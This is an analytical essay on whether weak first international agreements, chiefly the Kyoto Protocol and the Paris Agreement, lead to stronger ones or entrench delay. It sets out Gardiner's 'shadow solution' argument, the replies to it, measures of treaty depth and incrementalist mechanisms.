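# Whether weak first agreements lead to stronger ones or delay them

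## What a weak first agreement is, and what each side claims about it

When a danger crosses borders, governments have to agree on how to limit it together, because no higher authority can order them to act. Their first agreement is often weak. It states a shared aim, sets up some meetings and reporting duties, and leaves each government free to do roughly what it already planned. Diplomats tend to defend such agreements as first steps toward stronger ones. Critics reply that a weak agreement can take the place of a strong one, because it lets governments appear to be acting. The argument has gone on for decades over climate change and has also come up over the ozone layer, nuclear weapons and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

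The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty negotiated in Japan in 1997, drew both verdicts. Developed countries agreed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012, while developing countries took on no limits. In March 2001 the United States, then the largest emitter, rejected the treaty. The remaining governments met in Bonn that July and, to general surprise, settled enough of the outstanding rules for it to survive. A British minister called it "a brilliant day for the environment", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 July 2001* (2001). Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that delegates could now look their children in the eye. Others were more measured. Samoa's delegate, speaking for the small island states, described the protocol as "only a modest first step".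 Jan Pronk, the Dutch minister who chaired the conference, also spoke of a first step and added that "more must follow", as Eggleston (2001) reported for Radio Free Europe.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took up Wallström's remark in *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol* (2004). He thought Kyoto was much too weak, though people often said it demanded too much. At best, he argued, it was a prudent wait-and-see policy for people then alive. At worst it was "a sham" that produced a comfortable illusion of progress, and that illusion was itself an obstacle to dealing with warming. *We Never Had Paris* (Gardiner 2026) again calls Kyoto a sham and largely extends that verdict to the Paris Agreement of 2015. In the same issue of the journal as Gardiner's 2004 paper, the international relations scholar Elizabeth DeSombre replied in *Global Warming: More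 Common Than Tragic* (2004) that successful cooperation would start with measures so small that they seemed inconsequential. Those measures would set up an institutional and scientific process that would lead to much larger efforts.

Neither of them claimed that Kyoto did much by itself. They disagreed about what would come after it, which is hard to argue about without some way of saying how weak an agreement is.

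### Depth

The most useful measure of weakness is depth, which Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* as how far an agreement obliges states to move away from what they would have done without it. A weak agreement, in this sense, is a shallow one. The depth of a pollution treaty is the gap between the pollution it permits and the pollution that would have occurred without it.

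We can only estimate what would have happened without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using the level of whatever the treaty limits on the day of signing, or projecting the trend of the preceding years, and they admit that both methods are crude. Both make the START treaty's cut of about 40 percent in strategic nuclear warheads look deep, because they assume that the Soviet Union would otherwise have gone on arming as before, even though its political system was collapsing. They point out that nobody would measure what NATO achieved by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

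Depth is also different from adequacy. A treaty could make every government change its behavior substantially and still leave most of the damage in place. Gardiner calls Kyoto much too weak mainly in comparison with what future generations need, whereas Downs and colleagues compare a treaty with what states would have done anyway. They don't regard shallowness as a fault in itself, since a shallow agreement may be all that a problem requires.

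Legal force, broad membership and a good record of compliance are easy to mistake for depth, but a treaty can have all three without reducing emissions. Suppose the world consists of two countries, A, which emits 100 units a year, and B, which emits 60. Without a treaty, A's emissions would fall to 90 in ten years because it is closing old coal plants, and B's would rise to 80 because it is growing. Both countries sign a binding treaty that limits A to 92 units in the tenth year and B to 82. Inspectors check the figures, and both governments comply. World emissions that year are 170 units, the same as they would have been without the treaty. A's government can still truthfully announce that it has accepted a legal duty to cut emissions by 8 percent.

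Suppose the two countries had instead issued a joint statement with no legal force, in which A aimed for 80 and B for 75, and both had missed their targets.

| | A | B | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| In ten years, with no agreement | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Binding treaty: limit | 92 | 82 | 174 |
| Binding treaty: result | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Joint statement: target | 80 | 75 | 155 |
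| Joint statement: result | 84 | 78 | 162 |

Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth by what it calls for rather than what it achieves. By that measure, the treaty has no depth and the statement has a depth of 15 units. The statement's compliance rate is zero, but emissions end up 8 units lower than they would have been without it, about half of what it called for.

Kyoto became more like the treaty in this example while its legal form stayed the same. In Bonn, governments agreed to give countries credit for carbon that their forests and farmland absorb. Eggleston estimated that this meant a cut of 1.8 percent instead of 5.2, though the legal targets had not changed. In *Adaptation, Mitigation, and Justice*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson writes that people had once expected the protocol to lower developed countries' emissions by about 14 percent between 2000 and 2010. After Bonn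 and a further round of concessions in Marrakesh, it could have allowed them to rise by as much as 9 percent. When the protocol came into force in 2005, nearly every country except the United States and Australia was a party. Some of the remaining cuts were already under way. Gardiner notes that the European Union accepted its target knowing that German and British emissions had fallen, or were falling, for other reasons.

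Compliance is misleading in much the same way. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, counted more than 500 such agreements and found that scholars generally rated compliance as high, even though the environment was deteriorating. Crossen attributed this to shallow cooperation. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realizing that the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. States similarly mostly write treaties that they expect to keep. An ambitious agreement can also have poor compliance. Downs and colleagues cite the scholarly view that the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance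 problems. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

### The forms that weak agreements take

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later treaties, called protocols. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 is a standard example. It encouraged developed countries to stabilise their emissions, and it set up a regular conference of its members. At the first conference, in 1995, governments began the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol. Governments that use this design settle the easy parts first because they expect the first treaty to be a stepping stone to agreement on the hard ones.

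Under pledge and review, each government sets its own target and the parties review progress together. The Paris Agreement works this way. Each new national pledge is supposed to go further than the last. The parties also hold a "global stocktake" every five years, starting in 2023. It assesses only their collective progress, so it does not single out a government that has fallen short.

Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding. In Bonn, for instance, the European Union and five other countries issued a political declaration promising developing countries $410 million a year by 2005. A treaty can also have soft passages. Very late in the Paris talks, "shall" became "should" in a passage on what developed countries would contribute. The French hosts called it a typographical error, but a Malaysian negotiator quoted by Gardiner said the United States had objected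 to "shall".

A regime complex is a set of overlapping agreements and bodies that deal with one problem, with none in overall charge. In *After Paris*, Busby (2016) defends a similar arrangement for the climate, arguing that it may be futile to try to bring so many separate efforts under the United Nations. He calls this "good enough" governance, but leaves open whether the efforts together will be enough.

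An agreement's depth can't be judged from its form. Even a pledge that a government chooses for itself and no one can enforce is deep if the government would otherwise have done something quite different.

### What a weak agreement could do to the next one

Kyoto's defenders and its critics both made causal claims. A weak agreement is a stepping stone if it makes a strong agreement more likely, or brings it about sooner, than would otherwise have happened. The opposite effect, entrenchment, occurs when a weak agreement makes a strong one less likely or delays it. A weak agreement may also make no difference to what follows.

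DeSombre's reply to Gardiner is a moderate stepping-stone claim. The climate-justice group EcoEquity went further in *The Writing on the Wall* (2004): "We cannot take a second step until we secure the first". This means that a strong agreement requires a weak one first, which is much harder to defend, since a single strong treaty with no weak one before it would be a counterexample.

Gardiner makes an entrenchment claim in calling the illusion of progress an obstacle. *Bonn Voyage*, an essay published after the American withdrawal, makes another when it complains that Kyoto had taken up most of the attention in the climate policy debate for five years. A report from Oxford's James Martin Institute (2007) says that Kyoto gave "only an illusion of action". By itself, that is not quite an entrenchment claim, because an illusion entrenches weakness only if it changes what people do next.

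Gardiner's best-known term for such agreements is "shadow solution", a policy that serves the limited concerns of those with power while they present it as an answer to the real problem. The term is an accusation about whom the policy serves and how leaders describe it, not a prediction about what follows. A shadow solution could still lead to a stronger agreement, against the wishes of the people who designed it.

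The possibility that a weak agreement makes no difference gets the least attention. Whether a strong treaty follows may depend almost entirely on cheap technology, a disaster or a change of government. Optimists had expected Kyoto to be the first of a series of ever stronger agreements. According to Oppenheimer (2021), the rise of China, India and other developing economies upset that expectation, because their emissions were growing fast and the protocol set them no binding limits. One can read this as an outside shock that would have wrecked any plan. One can also blame the treaty, because exempting those countries formalized a division that later became hard to undo.

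A weak agreement can also make a strong one less likely soon but more likely in the long run. For example, the chance of a strong agreement might be 30 percent within ten years and 40 percent within thirty without a weak one, but 15 percent and 60 percent with one. The weak agreement would then be an obstacle over ten years and a stepping stone over thirty. If most of the harm would come early, the ten-year figure may be the only one that matters, so anyone making either claim should specify a date.

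### Compared with what?

All these definitions compare the weak agreement with what would have happened without it, and people imagine very different alternatives. In Bonn, people usually compared it with no agreement. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that even some of the more sceptical campaigners thought a weak agreement better than none. IPPR, a British think tank, warned that abandoning Kyoto would unravel climate legislation in most industrialised countries. Critics instead compare a weak agreement with the stronger one that governments might have reached if they had refused it. The choice of comparison nearly guarantees the answer, because almost any agreement looks better than none and a weak agreement always looks worse than a strong one.

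*Bonn Voyage* describes the choice more realistically, as one between completing Kyoto and starting again "with no guarantee of doing better". Refusal is a gamble, which the example of the two countries can illustrate with rough numbers. Their joint statement cuts 8 units, and a strong treaty might cut 60. If *p* is their chance of eventually getting the strong treaty after refusing the statement, and *q* is their chance after issuing it, then refusing is worth 60*p* units on average and issuing is worth 60*q* + 8(1 − *q*), or 8 + 52*q*. If *q* is 30 percent, issuing the statement is worth 23.6 units, and refusing does better only if *p* is above about 39 percent.

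If *p* is 35 percent, the statement does entrench weakness, since it lowers the chance of a strong treaty by five points. The two countries still do better on average by issuing it, with 23.6 units rather than 21. This calculation ignores time, which may be a serious omission, but it separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a weak agreement makes a strong one less likely, and whether governments should therefore refuse the weak one.

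It is very hard to estimate *p*, but the Kyoto talks provide some evidence. A conference in The Hague collapsed in November 2000, largely over how much credit countries should get for their forests. Eight months later, in Bonn, the European Union gave way on the point, and some observers remarked that the compromise would have satisfied the Americans in The Hague. By then the Americans had rejected the protocol. The collapse in The Hague had produced no stronger deal and had led to the loss of the largest emitter. This is a single case, though, and a new American president had taken office between the two meetings.

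When a strong treaty follows a weak one, the sequence alone doesn't show that the weak one led to it, because several explanations fit the same dates. Suppose a strong treaty arrives fifteen years after a weak one. The weak treaty may have built the trust and expertise that made the strong one possible. Or public alarm may have been growing all along, producing a weak treaty while it was mild and a strong one once it was intense. Or governments may have been ready for a strong treaty after eight years, then delayed it for seven more by pointing to the one they already had.

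The first United Nations stocktake under Paris credited the agreement with driving near-universal climate action, and cited projections of warming by 2100 that had fallen from 3.7–4.8 °C in 2010 to 2.4–2.6 °C in 2022. Gardiner objects that this correlation does not establish causation, since other things may have lowered the projections and some governments may have pledged changes they expected anyway. He is right, but the same objection applies to critics of the treaties. Global emissions kept rising after Kyoto and after Paris, which does not show that either treaty held back a better one. It would help more to know whether the negotiators of a strong treaty relied on data, inspectors or working habits left by the weak one, and whether ministers cited the weak treaty as a reason to wait.

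## The ethical case that weak agreements are shadow solutions, and the replies

Gardiner's complaint about Kyoto rests on a general argument about why governments keep producing weak agreements and then celebrating them. He and his critics have debated it mainly using Kyoto and Paris as examples, though he thinks the same pattern can appear with nuclear waste, soil erosion, financial deregulation and artificial intelligence. If he is right, later rounds will not correct a weak treaty, because the negotiators want it weak and their successors will too.

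### Passing the bill forward

Gardiner's *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) begins with the usual description of climate change as a tragedy of the commons. Every country would rather all countries cut their emissions than none, but each does best by leaving the cuts to others. In principle, governments can solve this kind of problem because they also deal with one another over trade and security, so they can agree on penalties that make free riding unprofitable.

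That description assumes that each government speaks for all its citizens, including those not yet born. Gardiner drops this assumption. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose each generation cares only about its own time and can do something that gives it 2 units of benefit but does 5 units of harm to every later generation. The second generation then inherits 5 units of harm, the third 10 and the fourth 15. Every generation after the first would have preferred that nobody did it. Yet each generation, when its turn comes, is still 2 units better off doing it, because it cannot undo what earlier generations did.

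Treaties help much less between generations. Countries that share a sea can threaten and reward each other, but the fourth generation can't punish the first or offer it anything. The first generation also has no selfish reason to want a deal, since it is the only one better off without one.

Real generations overlap, and most people care about their grandchildren. DeSombre made roughly this objection in *Global Warming*. Governments had already cooperated on long-term problems such as the ozone layer, which suggested to her that living people do not calculate their interests as narrowly as game theorists suppose. This is a fair point against the pure model, but Gardiner's argument requires only that people discount their descendants heavily, not that they ignore them, and the timing of climate damage makes that easy. Gardiner cites a 2021 study by Thiery and colleagues on the extreme events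 that people will live through. The changing frequency of such events makes relatively little difference to people who were over 55 in 2020, and treaty negotiators tend to be closer in age to this group than to the children who will be most affected. Children who were under 10 that year face about a fourfold increase even if warming stops at 1.5 °C.

Few people like to admit, even to themselves, that they are living at their grandchildren's expense. Gardiner uses the term "moral corruption" for the distorted ways of thinking and talking that help them avoid admitting it, such as complacency, selective attention and unreasonable doubt about the science. In this argument, a weak treaty serves the same purpose. In the 2006 paper, Gardiner describes a generation that negotiates "weak and largely substanceless global accords", hails them as triumphs and thereby seems to take the problem seriously.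 Because nobody has to be lying, this charge is milder than Radoslav Dimitrov's charge of "empty institutions", bodies that governments deliberately design not to deliver policy.

Gardiner's evidence includes the praise these agreements received. After Paris, Ban Ki-moon, the UN secretary-general, said that people could now look into the eyes of their children and grandchildren. Wallström had said nearly the same thing about Kyoto in 2001. But politicians would praise a strong agreement in the same words, so we can learn little from the praise until we know what the agreement contains.

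### Three bargains that look alike

The term "shadow solution" comes from a further observation, which Gardiner sets out most fully in *We Never Had Paris*. Governments negotiating over the climate could be trying to solve any of three bargaining problems. If leaders are good stewards, they want a deal that protects their citizens indefinitely. If they are biased toward their own generation, they want one that divides up the costs and benefits that arise while present voters are alive. If they are biased toward political and economic elites, they want one that suits those elites over the next few elections or business cycles.

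All three problems need international cooperation because in each one a country could try to let the others do the work, but the problems have different solutions. The table gives invented costs and benefits for three possible deals and represents the two kinds of bias simply as shorter time horizons.

| | Token deal | Modest cut | Deep cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, paid now | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Benefit in years 1–10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
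| Benefit in years 11–40 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Benefit after year 40 | 0 | 30 | 400 |
| Net result over 10 years | +1 | −3 | −38 |
| Net result over 40 years | +1 | +5 | −18 |
| Net result over all time | +1 | +35 | +382 |

Leaders who look ten years ahead choose the token deal, which brings them some applause and a quieter summit, while those who look forty years ahead choose the modest cut, and only stewards choose the deep one. Whichever deal they sign, they can make the same announcement, that the nations of the world have come together to protect the climate.

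Leaders who agree on the modest cut have overcome free riding, which is difficult. Their countries will emit less than they would have without the deal, so it has depth by the measure of Downs and colleagues. It is still a shadow solution, because it solves the forty-year problem but the leaders present it as the answer to the permanent one. So a shadow solution need not be a shallow agreement, although Gardiner thinks Kyoto was close to both.

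Gardiner read Kyoto as a set of cheap measures that would slow warming somewhat for people with another twenty to forty years to live. In a note to *The Global Warming Tragedy and the Dangerous Illusion of the Kyoto Protocol*, he considers two other explanations. Governments might have misunderstood the problem, which he thinks unlikely. Or they might have seen Kyoto as a necessary first step toward a complete solution, but then he asks why they were not in more of a hurry. That is a good question, because a government that regards a treaty as a first step ought to be visibly preparing the next ones.

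A weak treaty does not show which problem leaders were trying to solve, because perfect stewards who were free riding on each other would also sign one. In their commentary on *We Never Had Paris*, Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz find Gardiner's case convincing but say the failure was unexceptional, since global diplomacy normally fails at problems this hard. Another commentator, Fritsch (2026), notes in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets* that Gardiner does not trace strict causal chains from his general theory to what went wrong in Paris. Fritsch would add to the explanation that governments depend on private investors, who can move their money elsewhere. In his reply to the commentators, *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, Gardiner accepts that his theory is only part of the explanation but insists it is a necessary and central part.

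One item in Gardiner's case against Paris does seem to distinguish free riding from a bias toward the present. Analysts usually count the world as "on track" for a temperature limit if it has a 50 or 66 percent chance of staying below it. Gardiner compares the lower figure to a coin toss. Free riding explains why a country would do less than its share, but not why countries would collectively accept those odds, since each would want the shared target to be safe. A bias toward the present easily explains it. The evidence would be stronger if governments had chosen the odds, but the percentages come from the people who build the models, and Gardiner himself complains that nobody asked governments to choose.

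### A prediction that is hard to fail

Gardiner's theory predicts that governments will act, and will do more as the damage gets closer, because it begins to fall within the lifetimes of people in power and they become more willing to act for their own sake. In a 2011 book he illustrated this with a deliberately crude model of four generations of the rich and powerful across five periods of twenty years. In Gardiner's summary, the model gives very weak action from 1990 to 2009 and improved but still modest action from 2010 to 2029. After 2030 efforts to cut emissions improve again, but most of the added effort goes into adaptation, military spending and research on geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the planet. At every stage people can truthfully say that they did badly in the past and are now doing better.

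He therefore says that to refute him, critics would have to show that Paris achieved a great deal, and of the right kind, not just that it achieved something.

Gardiner describes his theory as a bold hypothesis that events could have falsified, and he counts its survival over a quarter of a century strongly in its favour. It was falsifiable, since he would have been wrong if governments had cut emissions fast enough to protect people in 2150. But the theory is consistent with inaction, a little action, or a little more action each decade. Only success would have counted against it, and very few people who followed the talks in 2004 expected success by 2026. DeSombre, on the other side, expected inconsequential measures followed by much larger ones. For most of the period the two of them predicted nearly the same thing, so the record to date gives little reason to prefer either view.

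The more specific parts of the forecast are more useful as tests. If governments after 2030 spend heavily on sea walls, armies and geoengineering while their efforts to cut emissions lag, that would support Gardiner, and the reverse would count against him. Even then, the evidence can plausibly be read either way. By his own figures, the largest international climate fund had in 2018 allocated 80 percent of its available money to cutting emissions and only 20 percent to adaptation, although countries such as Bangladesh wanted an even split. This seems to count against his forecast, since adaptation helps people sooner. Gardiner can reply that adaptation in Bangladesh would not protect the donors, and he presents the figures as evidence of unfairness.

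The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf has tried to refute the argument more directly. As Fritsch reports it, Moellendorf argued in 2022 that renewable energy had become cheaper than fossil fuel, so people alive today no longer had to pay to cut emissions for the benefit of future generations, and would not be tempted to pass the cost on to them. Fritsch answers that investors follow profit rather than price, and that fossil fuels remain more profitable without heavy state intervention. Gardiner adds that fossil fuels still supply over 80 percent of the world's energy, a share that has barely changed in nearly thirty years. These are good reasons to think that cheap renewables have not yet ended the conflict between generations, but they do not show that it is permanent. If it does fade, emissions could fall without a better treaty.

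### The defence of first steps

Defenders of weak climate treaties have used much the same words for a quarter of a century. When governments rescued the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Belgium's energy minister, Olivier Deleuze, said he could list at least ten shortcomings but preferred an imperfect living agreement to a perfect one that did not exist. After Paris, Nancy Knowlton, a coral reef expert at the Smithsonian Institution, conceded that the agreement did not go far enough and urged people not to let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Barack Obama promised it would pave the way for more progress "in successive stages".

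These remarks make different claims, which need different support. Deleuze compared Kyoto with nothing, and hardly anyone disputes that comparison. Obama predicted that one stage would lead to the next, which is a stepping-stone claim. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an international relations scholar and former diplomat, went further than either in 2015. In a passage that Gardiner quotes, she admitted that Paris fell woefully short as a traditional treaty, but argued that this was its greatest strength. She thought a loose, rolling set of national commitments was "the only approach that could work". If she was right, refusing a weak treaty has close to zero chance of producing a strong one, so refusal makes no sense.

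DeSombre's version is the most careful because she named a mechanism, the institutions and scientific process that small measures set up. She therefore advised people who thought Kyoto was weak to begin by persuading the United States to join.

Gardiner replies that after thirty years it is no longer acceptable to defend everything as a first step. The climate convention dates from 1992, Kyoto from 1997, the Copenhagen Accord from 2009 and Paris from 2015. In 2008 Yvo de Boer, then head of the UN climate secretariat, admitted that Kyoto had not reduced emissions but said governments could build on its "fabulous architecture" on the way to Copenhagen. At Copenhagen, governments abandoned most of that architecture in favour of voluntary national pledges.

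Gardiner's reply partly succeeds. An undated promise of later progress becomes less believable with each decade it goes unkept. Kyoto's record is also poor evidence for DeSombre's mechanism, because governments discarded the part of the treaty that was supposed to support the next one. But coverage did widen, from countries with only about 30 percent of world emissions under Kyoto's limits to more than 90 percent under the Paris pledges of 2015. We also cannot tell from thirty disappointing years how they would have gone if governments had refused to sign anything weak.

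Gardiner also denies that a first step has to be weak, and he doubts that weak ones work especially well. These points fully answer anyone who treats weakness as a requirement, as EcoEquity seemed to, or as a virtue in itself. They have less force against Deleuze, who said only that a weak first agreement was on offer, not that a first agreement had to be weak.

Gardiner responds to the plea that this is the best we can do for now by saying that the best we can do is not good enough, and that we should acknowledge the limits of present institutions without accepting them. This has some merit as a moral attitude, but it doesn't answer Slaughter. She made a claim about what is possible, and saying that it would be better if more were possible doesn't rebut it. However, she gives no argument for her claim, at least in the passage Gardiner quotes, so neither of them has shown what would have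 happened to a more demanding proposal in 2015.

Jen Iris Allan made a different criticism in a 2019 article on the "dangerous incrementalism" of the Paris Agreement. In the lines Gardiner quotes, she argues that the agreement largely repackages rules that had already proved inadequate. Her complaint is that Paris may not have been a step forward at all, and if each new agreement restates the last one, patience will not help. This fits the voluntary pledges well, since governments had made voluntary promises in 1992 and broken them. It fits the five-yearly stocktake less well, because even Gardiner calls the stocktake genuinely novel, though he thinks the first one failed to raise ambition.

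### Falling projections

The most substantial recent defence of the Paris Agreement comes from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), whose annual Emissions Gap Report compares governments' promises with what their temperature goals require. The 2025 report finds that global emissions rose by 2.3 percent in 2024 to a new high, and that staying on a path to 2 °C would take a cut of 35 percent by 2035. Yet, as Gardiner recounts, the report also insists that it would be wrong to interpret this as a failure of the Agreement, and calls it "indisputable" that Paris has been a pivotal force for climate action. It cites net-zero pledges, better governance and the spread of renewable energy, but above all a fall in projected emissions, and so in projected warming.

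The figures below come from the first UN stocktake and UNEP's reports, as cited by Gardiner and Bourban (2026) in *Climate Policy after Paris*.

| Date of projection | Source | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | UN stocktake | 3.7–4.8 °C |
| 2015 | UN stocktake | 3.0–3.2 °C |
| 2021 | UN stocktake | 2.6–2.7 °C |
| 2022 | UN stocktake | 2.4–2.6 °C |
| 2022, if countries also meet long-term net-zero targets | UN stocktake | 1.7–2.1 °C |
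| 2024, if countries keep their pledges | UNEP | 2.8 °C |
| 2024, under current policies | UNEP | 3.1 °C |
| 2025, under current policies | UNEP | 10% chance of more than 3.3 °C |

The stocktake figures fall steadily, but UNEP's figures for 2024 are higher than the stocktake's for 2022. Such figures depend heavily on whether they are based on what governments do or what they promise, and on the chosen probability of staying below them. In 2015, Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national pledges, projected warming of 2.7 °C, with even odds of staying below that. Its even-odds figure was still 2.7 °C in 2024, and the group used the word "stagnates" to describe the outlook in the title of that year's update.

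One of Gardiner's answers to the argument from falling projections is that it uses the wrong baseline. Governments set out to prevent dangerous warming, so he thinks we should judge them against that aim and not against how much worse things might have been. He argues by analogy that a team's supporters would want to replace a coach who promised a championship, lost nearly every game and then claimed credit for beating a couple of weak teams.

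They would, but partly because other coaches are available. The coach's record bears only on whether Paris has met its aim, which is a separate question from whether it has helped. An agreement that brought expected warming down from 3.5 °C to 3 °C would have failed by its own standard and still done a great deal of good. Gardiner is right that governments should not be congratulating themselves, but this does not show that the world would be better off without Paris, or that something better would have taken its place.

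His objection that other causes may explain the fall is stronger, and the word "indisputable" in the 2025 report does not allow for it. In 2019 UNEP reviewed ten years of its reports and found that emissions were roughly where it had expected them to be with no new climate policy after 2005. It called the period a lost decade. When China promised in 2015 that its emissions would peak by 2030, it may only have been stating what it already expected. A 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues credits Paris with progress on carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, but finds that economic growth offset the gain. The study is better evidence for UNEP's side than the projections are, but it supports a much smaller claim.

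Gardiner says the Paris Agreement wasted time and political attention, but that is true only if governments would otherwise have spent them on something better.

His stronger point is that a projection for 2100 assumes that current policies will last. Graphs that show "current policies" as the worst case leave out the possibility that governments will reverse them. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, so reversal is plausible, and a weak agreement with no penalties does little to prevent it.

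### Whether to replace Paris

Gardiner thinks governments should radically repurpose the Paris Agreement or, more likely, replace it. He proposes a global constitutional convention to design institutions that would protect future generations. Four commentaries accompanied his paper in the *Canadian Journal of Environmental Philosophy* in 2026. All broadly accepted his diagnosis, and the disagreement was about what to do next.

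Bourban once hoped to reform the Paris Agreement by adding a common standard for judging whether each country's pledge is fair. He gave up on that after the first round of revised pledges, and now objects that Gardiner's remedy would take too long. At current rates, the world will emit enough in about five years to commit itself to 1.5 °C of warming, and a new global regime would probably take much longer than that to set up. Bourban would focus instead on national and city governments, which can, without waiting for a treaty, end fossil fuel subsidies, tax carbon and change how people travel and heat buildings.

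Gardiner replies that cities, companies and universities have been acting on their own for decades and emissions are still far off course, so the urgency objection applies to this approach too. That is a good answer to Bourban's alternative, but it doesn't show that a convention would be quick. Gardiner observes that the American constitutional convention took a few months and that the new system was in place within a few years. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the American states had just fought a war together and already shared a congress. They were also replacing an earlier and much weaker agreement, the Articles of Confederation, so in Gardiner's example of rapid institutional change, a weak agreement came first. Bourban's objection stands for the near-term temperature limits, but it matters less for the dangers of the next century, which are Gardiner's main concern.

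Pressed by Bourban, Gardiner also takes a less stark position than the rhetoric of *We Never Had Paris* suggests. He does not rule out abandoning the UN process entirely, but says that governments could pursue a convention while continuing with it, and that each effort might help the other. A new regime might keep the temperature targets and some of the reporting. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the claim that Paris is an obstacle. If governments can pursue both at once, the obstacle is particular features of Paris, such as its rule that reviews must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", rather than the mere existence of a weak agreement.

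Shahar and Schmidtz agree with Gardiner's warning that we never had Paris, and add that "we were never going to have Paris". This raises a different difficulty for Gardiner, because if effective global cooperation was never likely, there was no stronger treaty for Paris to displace. They recommend local initiative and innovation. Gardiner answers that countries do not leave national defence to local initiative, and that problems which cross borders and generations are especially ill-suited to it.

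Hourdequin (2026), in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, worries that Gardiner's pessimistic diagnosis could be self-fulfilling. She reports that some of her students find it persuasive and conclude that ethics has no place in climate policy. They turn to the legal scholar David Weisbach, who would rely on self-interest, an approach that might require poor countries to pay rich ones to cut their emissions. Gardiner finds the students' reaction perplexing, since Weisbach himself has suggested that 2.5 °C or 3 °C may be a more realistic target than 2 °C. Hourdequin also suggests a less sinister source of weak agreements. Many people who care about the climate are sincerely torn between that concern and the comforts of their current lives, and they settle the conflict by deciding that no alternative is realistic.

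## How a weak agreement could lead to a stronger one

DeSombre thought that small climate measures would lead to larger ones because they would set up institutions and a scientific process. Other scholars have described in more detail how a weak agreement might do this, but they disagree about the mechanism. Incrementalists think it makes the next agreement easier to reach. Norm-builders think it gives campaigners a standard that governments find embarrassing to ignore. Defenders of regime complexes expect more from many overlapping bodies than from a single series of treaties.

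### Making the next step cheaper

Governments that want nearly every country in a treaty must accommodate countries with little money, expertise or administrative capacity. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that this is a large part of why so many treaties require little at first. Governments start with a "low obligational ante" and raise it as they gain experience. For example, European countries agreed in 1979 to cooperate on cross-border air pollution, then limited sulphur dioxide in 1985 and nitrogen oxides in 1988.

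Lack of capacity is a more innocent explanation of weak treaties than Gardiner's, but it doesn't cover every case. If it were the only reason, rich countries would take on strong duties early and poor countries would catch up with help. Under Kyoto, rich countries did go first, but their duties were weak.

The process starts before anyone signs, when government departments preparing a position have to argue with one another about what the country wants. Chayes and Chayes think these arguments sometimes lead them to discover new interests. Before the talks on the first ozone treaty, the American State Department had to clear its draft with nine other bodies, from NASA to the budget office. Once a treaty is in force, officials tend to follow it routinely, because reconsidering every rule takes time and anyone who proposes breaking one has to win over the rest. Some of these officials also helped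 write the treaty. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec wrote that early meetings under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have found it embarrassing to violate their own rules.

At regular meetings, the parties can compare reports on what each is doing and then tighten the limits. Tightening them is much easier if the treaty lets the parties change a technical annex by vote, because a new protocol has to go back to each country for ratification, and a dissatisfied government can block it or stay out.

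All of this requires countries to be able to measure what they are limiting. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met the requirement to report their use of the main chemicals involved. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. So even an agreement that requires only reports may need to include funding to help countries produce them.

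This learning may not require a treaty. The UN's environment programme convened the first conference on the ozone layer in 1977, eight years before governments signed any agreement on it. An international panel of scientists worked on climate change for two years before formal negotiations began in 1991. Governments might have kept learning from research and preparatory meetings without a weak treaty. Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have tested their account. They assume that states generally tend to comply, because they find this assumption useful for studying how to improve compliance. They say only that a lowest-common-denominator deal "may be the beginning" of more serious attention.

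*A model of dynamic climate governance* (Urpelainen, 2013) also assumes that present politics do not allow an immediate solution to global warming. It proposes that governments focus for now on building the technological and political potential for more ambitious cooperation later. They would pursue a series of feasible "small wins", guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive climate regime.

Small early steps could make a government willing to take a larger one later, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government would pay up to 25 units for a deep cut in emissions that currently costs 40, so it refuses. It does agree to a small solar panel subsidy programme that roughly pays for itself. If each five-year round of the programme lowers the cost of the deep cut by a quarter, the cost falls to 30 and then to 22.5, and the government accepts the cut after ten years. If lobbying by the new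 solar companies also raises the government's limit to 32, it accepts after five years.

The cost might have fallen even without the programme. If it fell 10 percent a round, it would drop below 25 after twenty-five years, so in the version without lobbying the programme brings the deep cut forward by fifteen years. But if the government had met a small target by claiming credit for forests it already had, the cost of the deep cut would have been no lower than without an agreement, and the agreement would have gained nothing. If a first agreement gives equal credit for such a programme and for existing forests, a government may well choose to claim the forests.

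If the incrementalists are right about a particular agreement, costs should fall faster in the activities it supports than in similar ones it does not. Over successive meetings, negotiators should also move from arguing about what each country emits to arguing about how much each should cut. It would count against the incrementalist view if countries were still disputing the same figures after ten years, or if the negotiators of the stronger treaty had to start again with new measurements and new staff.

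An agreement can also start small by having few members. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom noted that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than they eventually have. They gave a rational-choice argument for designing organisations this way, with the most committed countries starting by themselves and others joining later.

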